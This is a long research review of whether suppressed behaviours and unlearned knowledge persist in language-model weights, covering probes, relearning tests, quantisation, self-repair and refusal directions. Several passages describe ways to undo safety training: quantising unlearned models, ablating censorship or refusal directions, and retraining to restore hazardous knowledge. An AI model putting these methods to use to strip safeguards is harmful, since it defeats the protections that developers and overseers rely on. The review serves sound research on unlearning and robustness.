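Probes detected twists better in the suppressed story models than in a control model that had never seen any, so the suppressed models held information that story training alone doesn't provide. However, recognising a twist in a finished story is a different task from writing one.

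### Recovery without training

The objection no longer applies when the behaviour itself comes back, because the model must then be using the information. If the behaviour comes back without training, the model cannot have learned anything new, so the circuit must already have been in the suppressed model. The only remaining check is whether the intervention supplied any of the missing behaviour.

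Changing the prompt can reveal a suppressed ability without changing any weights. Jain and colleagues pre-trained a model using three different names for the same counting task. One name appeared with all the letters, and the other two only with *a*. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b* under the first name. The model could no longer count *a* under that name, but it still did so perfectly under the other two, provided that *b* had been common enough in pre-training.

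Frank reports a similar result in a real model. GLM-Z1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, accurately answered all 32 politically sensitive questions in English but refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong in Chinese. The facts were in the model, but only some prompts produced them. This is weaker evidence about a suppressed circuit than the counting experiment, because it doesn't show that the model ever answered those questions in Chinese.

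Quantisation rounds a model's weights without using any examples of the suppressed behaviour. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that quantising unlearned models brought retention of the supposedly forgotten knowledge back to about 89%. It attributes this to unlearning changing the weights so little that the original and unlearned models round to nearly the same values. For instance, 0.42 and 0.43 both become 0.4 when rounded to one decimal place.

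This explanation is incomplete, because rounding can also enlarge a small change. If suppression moved a weight from 0.449 to 0.451, rounding can leave it a full step away from where it would otherwise have been. Over many weights, these enlarged changes tend to offset the ones that rounding removes, so rounding may scramble the suppressing change more than it cancels it. Either way, rounding follows a fixed rule, so it can't have taught the model the missing knowledge.

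Pruning is slightly weaker evidence because Jain and colleagues used examples of the old task to choose the neurons. But each neuron was one row of a weight matrix, and a model of this size has roughly 10,000 rows. Choosing 15 of them conveys at most about 160 bits of information, far too little to specify the weights of a counting circuit.

Other methods use the original model. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) describes a way to repair abilities that fine-tuning damaged by accident. The method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned weights, splits each resulting matrix into components and removes those no larger than random noise would produce. This directly reverses part of the weight change. It can show that the rest of the change is compatible with the old ability, but it requires the original weights.

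The toxicity experiment by Lee and colleagues is only partly relevant here. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts without a separate reward model, and they present the work as a more natural setting for the question that Jain and colleagues asked. The weights stayed very close to their original values, so the vectors that promote swear words probably remained intact. But a small change in the weights is weaker evidence than the return of a behaviour, because small changes in many places can stop a circuit from working.

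### A signal below the threshold

How can a model keep a signal and yet show no trace of it in its output? Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, work out one way in a network small enough to follow by hand. It compresses 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructs them:

h = Ex, x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b).

E is the encoder, and U and b are the readout's weights and biases. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Two of the features, A and B, point in opposite directions along one axis in h.

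Samanta and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained the readout to stop reporting B. If B occurs alone with size m, the value that enters the ReLU is

z = qm + b_B,

where q measures how strongly B raises its own signal. In all 100 networks of this type, q was still positive after suppression. The signal still grew with B, but the bias b_B kept it mostly below zero, where ReLU hid it.

They then restored that one bias to its original value and measured the effect with AUROC, the probability that a random input with B gets a higher score than a random input without it (0.5 is chance). AUROC rose from 0.505 to 0.815, compared with 0.853 before suppression in a subset of these networks. With the detection threshold set to allow about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

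A larger output alone would not have shown recovery. When Samanta and colleagues replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, the output for B rose strongly, but AUROC fell to 0.159 because the output was now high when only A was present. Similarly, a model that has started to refuse everything should not count as having recovered refusal, so a test of recovery also needs harmless prompts.

However, changing the bias back doesn't always work. In a network with an additional trainable layer, it raised AUROC only from 0.509 to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. In a network with GELU, a smooth function without a hard cut-off at zero, suppression shrank the output by about 95% but AUROC stayed at 0.851, so there was nothing to uncover.

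The outcome also changed when the encoder could learn during suppression. When it learned at the same rate as the readout, the length of B's vector in the encoder fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias left AUROC at chance. Training on the other 15 outputs alone caused nearly the same loss, but only if B still occurred in the inputs. Samanta and colleagues explain this as interference. In their setting, B is independent of the other features, so its presence in h disturbs the reconstruction of those features without helping it, and training reduces the disturbance by shrinking B's vector.

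This suggests that what survives depends on which weights the suppression can change and how far it changes them. Further training on unrelated material might wear down a hidden signal instead of reviving it. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models behave the same way.

### Detection and routing

Frank proposes a more general account, in which a model first detects a kind of content, then routes it to a type of response, and finally generates the text. On this account, post-training mainly changes the routing, so the model can still recognise a sensitive question and still has the knowledge to answer it.

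To test this, Frank removed the direction for political sensitivity from the activations of four models while they ran. Unlike a probe, this tests whether the direction causes the censorship. Frank reports that in three of the models, accurate answers replaced censorship. But across 32 answers from this test, accurate ones rose only from 15 to 17 and evasive ones fell from six to four. Those three models had refused only about 4% to 10% of a set of mostly political prompts before the intervention, so there was little suppression to remove.

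Qwen3-8B, which had refused 24% of such prompts, stopped refusing after the intervention, but only 1% of its 96 answers were accurate. Another 39% described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and 20% gave a wrong date. Frank's explanation is that the direction carried facts about the topic as well as the signal to censor it. If so, it may be impossible in some models to remove the suppression and keep the knowledge.

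Frank mostly compares models from different companies rather than one model before and after post-training. Yi-1.5-9B detects political content but refused none of the English prompts, which shows that detection doesn't always lead to censorship. The comparison can't show that post-training left a particular model's earlier circuits unchanged. Frank also describes the three stages as a framework, not as a traced circuit.

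### Reading the weights directly

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, avoid probes by using networks whose weights a person can read. Each two-layer network learns a logical formula made of several clauses, such as "x1 and x5 and x7 and x9". It should answer yes if all the variables in at least one clause are true. After training, some first-layer neurons have large positive weights on exactly the variables of a clause, so the stored clause is visible in the weights.

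One experiment tested three methods for removing a network's knowledge of a single clause. Gradient ascent increases the network's error on the target clause. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to do better on that clause, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original. Distillation trains a student network to imitate the original on everything except the target clause.

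All three stopped the network from recognising the target clause. Kodama and colleagues then fine-tuned each network for up to 60 epochs (passes through the data) and recorded when it again recognised 80% of the target cases.

| Method | Change in clause weights | Trained on target clause | Trained on all clauses | Trained on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 epochs | 9 epochs | 37 epochs; 54% of runs failed |
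| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 epochs | 10 epochs | 14 epochs; 17% of runs failed |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 epochs | All runs failed | All runs failed |

The change is the cosine distance between the clause's original weights and its weights after removal, averaged over the neurons that detect clauses. A value of 0 means the pattern is the same, and 1 means there is no resemblance. Gradient ascent and the task vector left the pattern almost unchanged. Cosine distance doesn't depend on the size of the weights, so they could still have shrunk, perhaps enough to push the signal below the network's threshold.

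The last column is the best evidence that the old knowledge was still in the network. The fine-tuning data contained no examples of the target clause, so the network couldn't have learned it from that data. The distilled student, which is close to a control that never learned the clause, never recovered it from such data.

Kodama and colleagues argue that recovery reverses the removal. For each neuron and clause in the task-vector networks, they compared the weight change during recovery with the change during removal. For target clauses, 97% to 100% of the length of the recovery change lay along the same line as the removal change. But in the edited language models of Glass and colleagues, the update was almost at a right angle to the one that would have undone the edit.

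This measure doesn't establish reversal, though reversal is plausible here because the weights had moved so little. The measure ignores sign, so a step further from the original weights would score as highly as a step back. It also compares very short vectors, with one number per variable in the clause, and two random vectors of four numbers already overlap by 42% on average. The variables in a clause play the same role, so any training will tend to move their weights together. Even clauses that nobody had removed scored 91% to 100%.

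### When the information seems to be gone

A failed probe doesn't prove that the information was removed either. In Samanta and colleagues' networks with a trainable encoder, a linear probe for B scored 0.511, barely above chance. A more flexible classifier based on decision trees still scored 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression, so some information about B remained. Its score fell to 0.502 when they added a little noise to the activations, which shows that the remaining signal was fragile.

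*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs an extreme case. A small classifier sorts news articles into four topics using the activations h of a fixed language model. It computes v = Bh, then z = Av + b, and reads the topic from z. Before release, the developer sets A and b to zero and multiplies B by a scale s. This makes z zero for every article, so no probe on z, however flexible, can recover any information about the article. But for any s above zero, the scaled B still extracts the features that the classifier needs.

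Suppose someone tries to restore the ability by training A alone. The gradient for A is proportional to v, and therefore to s. A change in A also affects z through v, so its effect is multiplied by s again. With plain gradient descent, training at scale s is thus equivalent to training the unscaled version with the learning rate multiplied by s². At s = 0.01, this is a ten-thousandth of the original rate, and at s = 0 the gradient is zero.

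The experiment uses fourteen scales from 1 to 0, and all the released versions give identical outputs. They would appear equally empty under a probe on z, but a probe on v could separate the thirteen that still compute something from the one that doesn't. Even the version with s = 0 resists only this attack, because someone who could also change B could retrain it from h.

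## What does fast relearning prove?

When a suppressed behaviour returns after far less training than it takes to learn for the first time, the model must have kept something that helps. Testing this requires only further training and a measure of the behaviour, without probes or a map of the model's circuits. With the right controls, the test can show that information survived the suppression, but not that a circuit did. Relearning can also be slow even when the information is still there.

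### The comparison behind the argument

A step count means little by itself. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that relearning time lacks a reliable baseline, so nobody can tell whether a given number of steps uncovered a hidden fact or taught it again. A never-learned control supplies the baseline, and the saving is then

1 − (steps for the suppressed model / steps for the never-learned control).

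By this measure, the suppressed models in Jain and colleagues' letter-counting experiments saved 33% of the steps in the weakly relevant case and 78% to 98% in the strongly relevant case.

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| A never-learned model that receives the same training | The relearning data teach the behaviour this quickly to any model |
| The same data, learning rate and number of updates | One model simply received a stronger training signal |
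| Tests on items absent from the relearning data | Training taught the tested items directly |
| A similar training history before the suppression | One model adapts faster than the other for unrelated reasons |

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) included a control model that had never learned the forgotten examples. Its accuracy on them stayed at 50%, while unlearned models recovered. The learning rate also matters, because stored features can be intact but hard for training to reach, as in the news classifier with scaled-down weights. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) warns that some relearning tests add so much new information to a model that they re-teach what unlearning may have removed.

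### Testing on facts that the training left out

Deeb and Roger use a test that doesn't depend on step counts. They apply unlearning to a set of facts, retrain the model on some of them (T), and test it on the rest (V). The facts have to be independent, so that knowing those in T doesn't help anyone guess those in V. If the retrained model can answer questions about V, that knowledge must have been in its weights before retraining.

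Their definition of removal uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let θ be the original weights, U the unlearning procedure and Y the answer to a question. The information is gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has successfully unlearned that date, its weights should not differ in any predictable way from what they would have been had the year been 1949.

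The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from pre-training: dates of twentieth-century events, questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, and questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Each run trained on 628 items and tested on another 157. One of the unlearning methods raised the model's error on the forgotten texts while lowering it on others, one disrupted its activations on those texts, and one trained it on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger measured

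recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on V / accuracy of the original model on V,

with both models first retrained on T. The original model therefore gets the same practice with the question format. For every method, the recovery rate was at least 88%, provided that unlearning had cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material.

The 88% slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing also earns points. Suppose the original model scores 70% on questions with four options. A model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, which would count as a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% means a score of 61.6%, which is 81% of the original model's lead over guessing. Deeb and Roger also picked the learning rate that gave the best accuracy on V, which raises the measured recovery a little. Both effects are far too small to account for the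 result.

Retraining a model on the facts it will be tested on can't support the same conclusion, because a model that had lost a fact could learn it again from the training data. Only how fast it relearned could then count as evidence. In the held-out design, the model is fine-tuned on some of the forgotten facts (T) and tested on others (V) that don't appear in the training data. Roger explains in a companion post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, that the fine-tuning should make the model "try" to answer. Unlearning hid T and V in the same way, so training that reveals T can reveal V too.

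Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, applied the same principle to single names. After they made a Llama 2 model unlearn Harry Potter texts, it answered "Emily" when asked who campaigns for the house-elves. They then retrained it on excerpts with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed, and it answered "Hermione Granger" again. In this test and in one with invented book titles, more than 70% of the withheld names came back after brief unlearning, but fewer did after longer unlearning. With the book titles, recovery also declined after about 40 steps of relearning, so the result depends on when it is measured.

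The held-out design depends on the facts being independent of one another. To ensure this, Deeb and Roger also tested randomly generated birthdays, which can't be inferred from one another. But models don't know these birthdays from pre-training, so they first had to be taught by fine-tuning, and unlearning then appeared harder to undo. Tests on facts taught by fine-tuning may therefore make suppression look more thorough than it is for knowledge from pre-training. Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned their Llama 2 model on the Harry Potter material before making the model unlearn it.

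### The form of the relearning data

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether texts on the same topic restore knowledge best, as one might expect if relearning revives stored knowledge. When every dataset got the same number of training steps and each run was scored at its best point, related texts lost most of the advantage they had shown in the benchmark BLUR. BLUR had compared datasets of different sizes after one pass through each, so the larger ones had produced more updates. For the Harry Potter material, "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as texts about the characters.

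Yoon and colleagues then compared topic with wording in TOFU, a dataset of questions about 200 invented authors. They took a Llama 2 chat model that had learned all of them, made it unlearn ten, and tested whether it could still give those authors' full names. One relearning set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for different authors' full names in the same wording as the test. They scored each set's similarity to the test questions by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another, on a scale where 1 means identical. The same-wording set scored 0.45 and the same-author set 0.23.

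The same-wording questions consistently restored more names than the same-author questions. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the same-wording questions restored names within a few relearning steps, while the same-author questions restored none even after many. The same-author questions contain the names that the test asks for, so seeing the answer in training helped less than practising the right kind of reply.

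This result is consistent with a wrapper that blocks one form of reply and leaves the names in place, but nobody traced such a wrapper here. The two sets also differ in more than wording, because only one trains the model to give names in answer to a question. Yoon and colleagues attribute the effect to syntax, but the type of answer could explain it equally well.

The choice of relearning data seriously complicates the speed argument. The phrasing of the training questions can make a name seem either permanently lost or barely hidden in the same suppressed model.

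### A secret that returned in one step

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a four-layer transformer to complete a prefix with a secret, then traced this behaviour to one of its 32 attention heads. Editing that head changed 0.76% of the model's parameters and cut the probability of the secret from 1.000 to 0.00013. One step of gradient descent on the secret, apparently the fastest recovery possible, raised the probability above 0.90 again. Edits elsewhere in the model took two or three steps to reverse.

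Rupa and Andy conclude that a secret which returns after one training step was never removed. But they trained on the secret itself and had no control model that had never learned it. A small network may be able to learn one short string in a step or two, especially at a high learning rate. They also report that the unedited model, which already knew the secret, took two steps, so differences of a step or two between the edits mean very little.

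Rupa and Andy cite a probe that scored 100% on the edited model as further evidence. However, the model held only one secret, so the probe had to recognise just one memorised string. They describe such a probe in a related experiment as saturated by construction.

During 50 steps of fine-tuning on background text that didn't contain the secret, the probability the edited model gave the secret stayed below 0.0026. In a randomly initialised network given the same training, it stayed below 0.016. This training therefore didn't recover the secret, whereas a similar test did recover the facts in Deeb and Roger's study. This doesn't prove that the secret was gone, since background text might not affect whatever was blocking it, but the single-step result is now the only behavioural evidence that it remained.

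The secret was also a planted fact, and planted texts may leave different traces from naturally memorised ones, even in the same model. In a separate experiment on the language model Pythia-70M, Rupa and Andy fitted a probe to texts that the model had memorised in pre-training. The probe scored a planted string at chance (50%) at six of seven depths and at 52% at the other.

### Forgetting that training did not reverse

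Sometimes relearning fails altogether. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, call forgetting reversible if brief relearning restores roughly the original performance, and irreversible if performance stays near its post-unlearning level. They tested six unlearning methods on the language model Yi-6B, using scientific abstracts and code. The table shows accuracy for gradient ascent before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning.

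| Learning rate of unlearning | Removal requests | Accuracy on forgotten texts | Accuracy on texts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 100 | 78.9% → 16.8% → 80.8% | 65.5% → 14.4% → 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 100 | 78.9% → 9.1% → 80.0% | 65.5% → 6.2% → 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 6 | 78.9% → 36.3% → 70.5% | 65.5% → 36.1% → 58.7% |
| 0.00003 | 100 | 78.9% → 0.0% → 2.1% | 65.5% → 0.0% → 1.8% |

Performance after unlearning doesn't predict which case applies. When Xu and colleagues trained the model on random labels for 100 requests, accuracy on the forgotten texts fell to 0.1% at a learning rate of 0.000005 and to 0.0% at 0.00003. Relearning restored accuracy to 80.8% in the model trained at the lower rate, but only to 4.3% in the other.

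To see what differed inside the models, they compared activations layer by layer. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which activations vary most, and they checked whether these directions had turned or the activations had shifted along them. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, ignoring rotation. Fisher information estimates how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight. The activations kept most of their structure in reversible cases but changed substantially in irreversible ones.

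These measures describe the model as a whole. A narrow behaviour may account for so little of the variation in activations that losing it would hardly change the PCA and CKA results. In the irreversible case in the table, unlearning also destroyed performance on the texts it was meant to preserve. Xu and colleagues reserve the term "irreversible forgetting" for damage limited to the target, and call this wider collapse catastrophic. This case shows that training can damage a model beyond quick repair, but not that it can delete one piece of knowledge while leaving the rest intact.

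The basic relearning test retrains models on the forgotten texts, and accuracy sometimes rose to 83.8%, well above the original 78.9%. Relearning must have taught those models something new, so it is hard to say how much of the rest of their gain was revived knowledge.

### Slow relearning from intact representations

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest counterexample to the idea that slow relearning implies deletion. Its experiments train transformers with 12.6 million parameters on an artificial grammar. Each sequence starts as a single symbol. Each symbol expands into a pair, and four rounds of expansion produce 16 tokens. At every level, a symbol has six interchangeable expansions, which work like synonyms.

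They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only three of the six expansions for each symbol. The deleted expansions soon fell from half of all expansions in the models' output to almost none. But the models could still interpret them, since replacing an expansion in the context with its deleted synonym hardly changed the activations that predict the final token. The models lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

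The two changes respond differently to the learning rate η, which points to different causes. The optimiser, Adam, gives every update roughly the size η, whatever the strength of the gradient. If successive updates point the same way, a weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If they fluctuate at random, it moves only about η√t. Reaching a distance D therefore takes

t ≈ D/η under consistent updates and t ≈ (D/η)² under random ones.

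Tripling the learning rate should make a change driven by a consistent training signal 3 times faster and one driven by accumulated noise 9 times faster. Luo and colleagues found the first pattern for the suppression of the output and the second for the loss of understanding. They conclude that the training signal suppresses the output, while noise slowly erodes the representations. Pulling the weights back towards their pre-trained values delayed or prevented the erosion without undoing the suppression.

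To test recovery, they took models from many points during the suppression training and retrained them on the full grammar. They counted the steps until deleted expansions again made up 45% of the output at a given level. Before suppression, the share was 50%. For comparison, they trained the same architecture from random initialisation.

| Level of the grammar | After the output changed, before understanding eroded | At the end of suppression training |
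|---|---|---|
| Top (4) | Faster than from random initialisation, with the largest advantage | Faster |
| 3 | Faster | Slower |
| 2 | Faster | Slower |
| Bottom (1) | Slower | Slower |

At every level, relearning took longer after longer suppression training. Relearning time began to rise while a linear probe could still identify the symbols behind deleted expansions almost perfectly. Luo and colleagues had fitted that probe only to expansions that remained in use, so it worked only if the model represented deleted expansions in the same way.

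Relearning slowed down because continued training kept lowering the probability of the deleted expansions after they had stopped appearing in the output. An expansion with a probability of one in a million and one with a probability of one in a billion are both unlikely to appear in a few thousand samples, but training has to raise the second probability further. With Adam, a stronger gradient doesn't make up for this difference, because each step stays about the same size.

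At the bottom level, relearning was slower than fresh learning from every starting point, including those where the representations were intact. A random network starts with nearly uniform predictions and learns which tokens form pairs within a few steps. The suppressed network gives certain pairs a probability near zero and first has to unlearn this. A researcher who looked only at this level would conclude that nothing had survived.

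The relearning experiment used one grammar and one random seed. Random initialisation is also a generous comparison, because a never-learned control trained only on the three remaining expansions would also have learned to avoid the others and might have been just as slow at the bottom level. But that wouldn't affect the main result, which compares the same model at different times and shows that relearning slowed down before the representations changed.

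### General features can look like memory

Luo and colleagues used a better control in a second experiment, on natural language. They trained a model with about 34 million parameters on passages that switched at random between English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps. They retrained it on the bilingual text from four points, and compared it with a model that had learned only English and with a random network.

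After 100 steps of English-only training, the model relearned French almost at once. After 1,000 steps or more, relearning took nearly as long as the English-only model took to learn French for the first time. Unlike in the grammar, this slowdown accompanied a loss of the ability to represent French sentences. Relearning speed can therefore track what a model has kept, even if it isn't a reliable measure.

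The English-only model still learned French much faster than the random network. It had never seen French in training, so it could only have benefited from what the two languages share. If the random network had been the only control, this advantage would have looked like retained knowledge of French.

Matching the control's behaviour isn't enough either, as Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) show in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They made six versions of a partly pre-trained OLMo-2-1B by continuing its pre-training on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text for each, then gave all six identical supervised fine-tuning. The version last pre-trained on ordinary web text and the one last pre-trained on safety-related text refused harmful requests about equally often and differed by about one point on other tests.

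The same preference training then reduced refusal by 32.2 percentage points in the web version and by 24.0 in the safety version, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts and three seeds. The safety text had this protective effect only when it came last in pre-training, and the effect nearly disappeared when that final stretch was a tiny fraction of the total.

Further training exposed a difference that behavioural tests had missed, which supports the idea behind relearning tests. But the result also means that a suppressed model and a control can learn at different speeds because their pre-training ended differently, rather than because one of them once had the behaviour. Lu and colleagues measured the loss of refusal, so we don't know how much such a difference would affect its return.

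### What speed cannot show

Fast relearning doesn't identify the circuit that produces the recovered behaviour, even in a well-controlled experiment. Fine-tuning might have unblocked the original circuit, or it might have built a new one from features that survived suppression, which could take just as few steps.

The held-out design has the same limit. It shows that the facts in V were still in the weights, but training on T could have built a new connection from stored facts to answers. Because V's facts are stored in a similar way, that connection might also work for them. The model would then be retrieving old knowledge through a partly new circuit.

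Deeb and Roger's design requires that training on T doesn't improve performance on V in a model that has learned neither. This holds for random birthdays but not for a behaviour such as refusal. A model that has never refused anything could learn to refuse questions about fraud by training on refusals of questions about weapons, because it can already recognise both as harmful. Recovery on an untrained topic would therefore be evidence that a model had kept some of its original refusal behaviour only if a control model that had never learned to refuse improved less with the same training.

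Glass and colleagues measured refusal in their edited models only at the end of fine-tuning, so their results don't show how quickly it came back. Even if it came back quickly, fine-tuning could have either reactivated a dormant refusal circuit or built a new link to refusal from harm detection that was still intact. Distinguishing the two requires identifying which components produce the recovered refusals.

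## Do models hold spare routes before any fine-tuning?

A chat model might contain a second circuit that can refuse harmful requests but contributes little while the main one is working. An edit that disables the main circuit would leave this spare route in place, and fine-tuning might only have to strengthen it to restore refusal. Researchers have found spare routes for a simple grammatical task. For refusal, they have found several directions, and some features that switch on only when others are off, but no case where a spare route took over after a weight edit.

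### How GPT-2 small picks a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". A logit is a token's score before the model converts all the scores into probabilities. GPT-2 small averages 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John" (e^3.56 ≈ 35).

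The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and relies mainly on three groups. Duplicate token heads detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Three name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

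Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This erases the information about which name to copy. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now wrote "Mary" to the output, and the paper calls the eight most influential ones backup name mover heads.

In the intact model, four of the backups closely resembled name movers, two copied both names equally, one attended more to the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. The spare route therefore includes some heads that behave differently from the name movers while the main route is working.

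Ordinary ablation can easily miss such backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers by how much removing each one alone hurt the model's performance. This ranking barely distinguished the eight backup heads from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Ranking the heads by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed raised the AUROC to 0.94. A search for a spare refusal circuit would likewise have to start with the main refusal circuit already disabled.

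Even the 26-head circuit doesn't include everything the model can use. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model differently. The largest gap they found was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

### Taking over and ceasing to oppose

A model can keep its performance after an ablation without having a spare route. Suppose one component adds 1 to the logit of the right answer and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. If we remove the first component, the second stops subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 rather than 1. The apparent 70% repair comes entirely from the lost subtraction, and no other component replaces the first one's contribution. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this anti-erasure.

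GPT-2 small has heads that lower the score of the name that the name-mover heads promote. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this opposition is already present in the intact model, and that earlier work mostly looked for compensating heads only after deleting something. It tested how heads responded to interventions of different strengths on the name task. All seven heads that followed its predicted pattern were counterweights, which oppose the main signal in normal operation. This is a serious objection to treating all compensation as backup, but results from seven heads can't rule out that other heads take over after a deletion.

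*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures the sources of compensation separately in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. With ten retrieval heads removed, the correct answer's logit was 0.97 higher than it would have been if no other component had reacted. Part of this came from the model's final normalisation and from copy-suppressing heads, which lowered the logit less than before. The largest part, 0.51, came from the net change in all the remaining heads and MLPs. With twenty or more heads removed, that part was at least twice as large as the effect of reduced copy suppression.

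The study calls the 0.51 a backup response, but the figure includes every MLP. Some of those MLPs may have stopped opposing the answer rather than started supporting it, so 0.51 doesn't measure takeover alone.

A separate experiment on Pythia-410M quantised retrieval heads instead of removing them, and again found compensation. Quantised heads still work, but less accurately, so quantisation resembles a partial weight edit more than full ablation does.

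### Self-repair in larger models and ordinary text

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested whether a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family compensates when one of its attention layers is disrupted. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect.

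Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Increased attention mattered most after early ablations, but at layer 23 of 32 almost all the compensation came from MLPs that suppressed the answer less than before. Compensation was also most predictable at layer 23, so the study's strongest statistical result is mostly not evidence of a spare attention circuit.

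Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't rely on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for it. They speculate that training sometimes breaks components and so favours redundancy, but they didn't test this.

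Rushing and Nanda extended the measurements to single heads, ordinary text and several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. They define self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct contribution to that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

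Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. For some tokens the model compensated for more than the head had contributed, so its prediction improved without the head. The neurons responsible also changed from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

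Part of the effect is simple arithmetic. Before computing its logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor S that depends on the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the new factor S′ is smaller too and everything that remains counts for more. When no other component reacts, the logit changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

If a logit is 15, a head contributes 0.5 to it, and S/S′ = 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5. More than half the head's contribution seems to have been repaired, although no other component took over its role. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat this figure as a rough guide.

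Rushing and Nanda also found better evidence for spare capacity. The backup heads in GPT-2 small move names in ordinary text, even when the name movers are intact. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups moved names on the original task too. This fits what they call the iterative inference hypothesis, in which several heads can do the same job and the first to do it removes the signal that the job still needs doing.

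The hypothesis doesn't seem to hold for every task. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that attention heads that continue a repeated sequence don't seem to be repaired. It is unknown whether refusal is more like moving names or continuing a sequence.

Layers in more recent models also often counteract each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what neighbouring layers write in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer partly reverses what the previous one wrote, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both contributions have the same length, the second cancels 20% of the first. The paper also reports that intervening on one layer makes the next adjust its correction to match.

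The pattern developed during pre-training. In OLMo 7B it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. It doesn't occur in GPT-2, so estimates of self-repair from GPT-2 may not apply to newer models. Patrawala and colleagues studied how layers correct each other in normal operation, not how well a model recovers after losing a component.

### One refusal direction can serve several circuits

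Arditi and colleagues found that erasing a single direction stops most refusals. The model could still have spare refusal routes, because several circuits could detect different reasons to refuse and write to that same direction. The result identifies a point that the refusal signal passes through, but doesn't show how many routes lead there.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) finds that refusal in one small model depends on something even narrower, a single feature. The study uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Of the features that make up the refusal direction, only one carried its causal effect. That feature promotes "As", a common opening word in refusals, and its Chinese equivalent. The study compares refusals with wrong answers, so it may reveal little about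 harmful requests. It illustrates how a behaviour can depend on one output feature, however many circuits contribute to it.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* measures how far apart the directions for eleven categories of refusal are, ranging from hate speech to vague requests. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for any two categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. Yet adding any of the directions made the models refuse harmful and harmless prompts alike. The refusals differed mainly in wording. Directions from vague requests produced short expressions of confusion, for instance, while others produced moral judgements.

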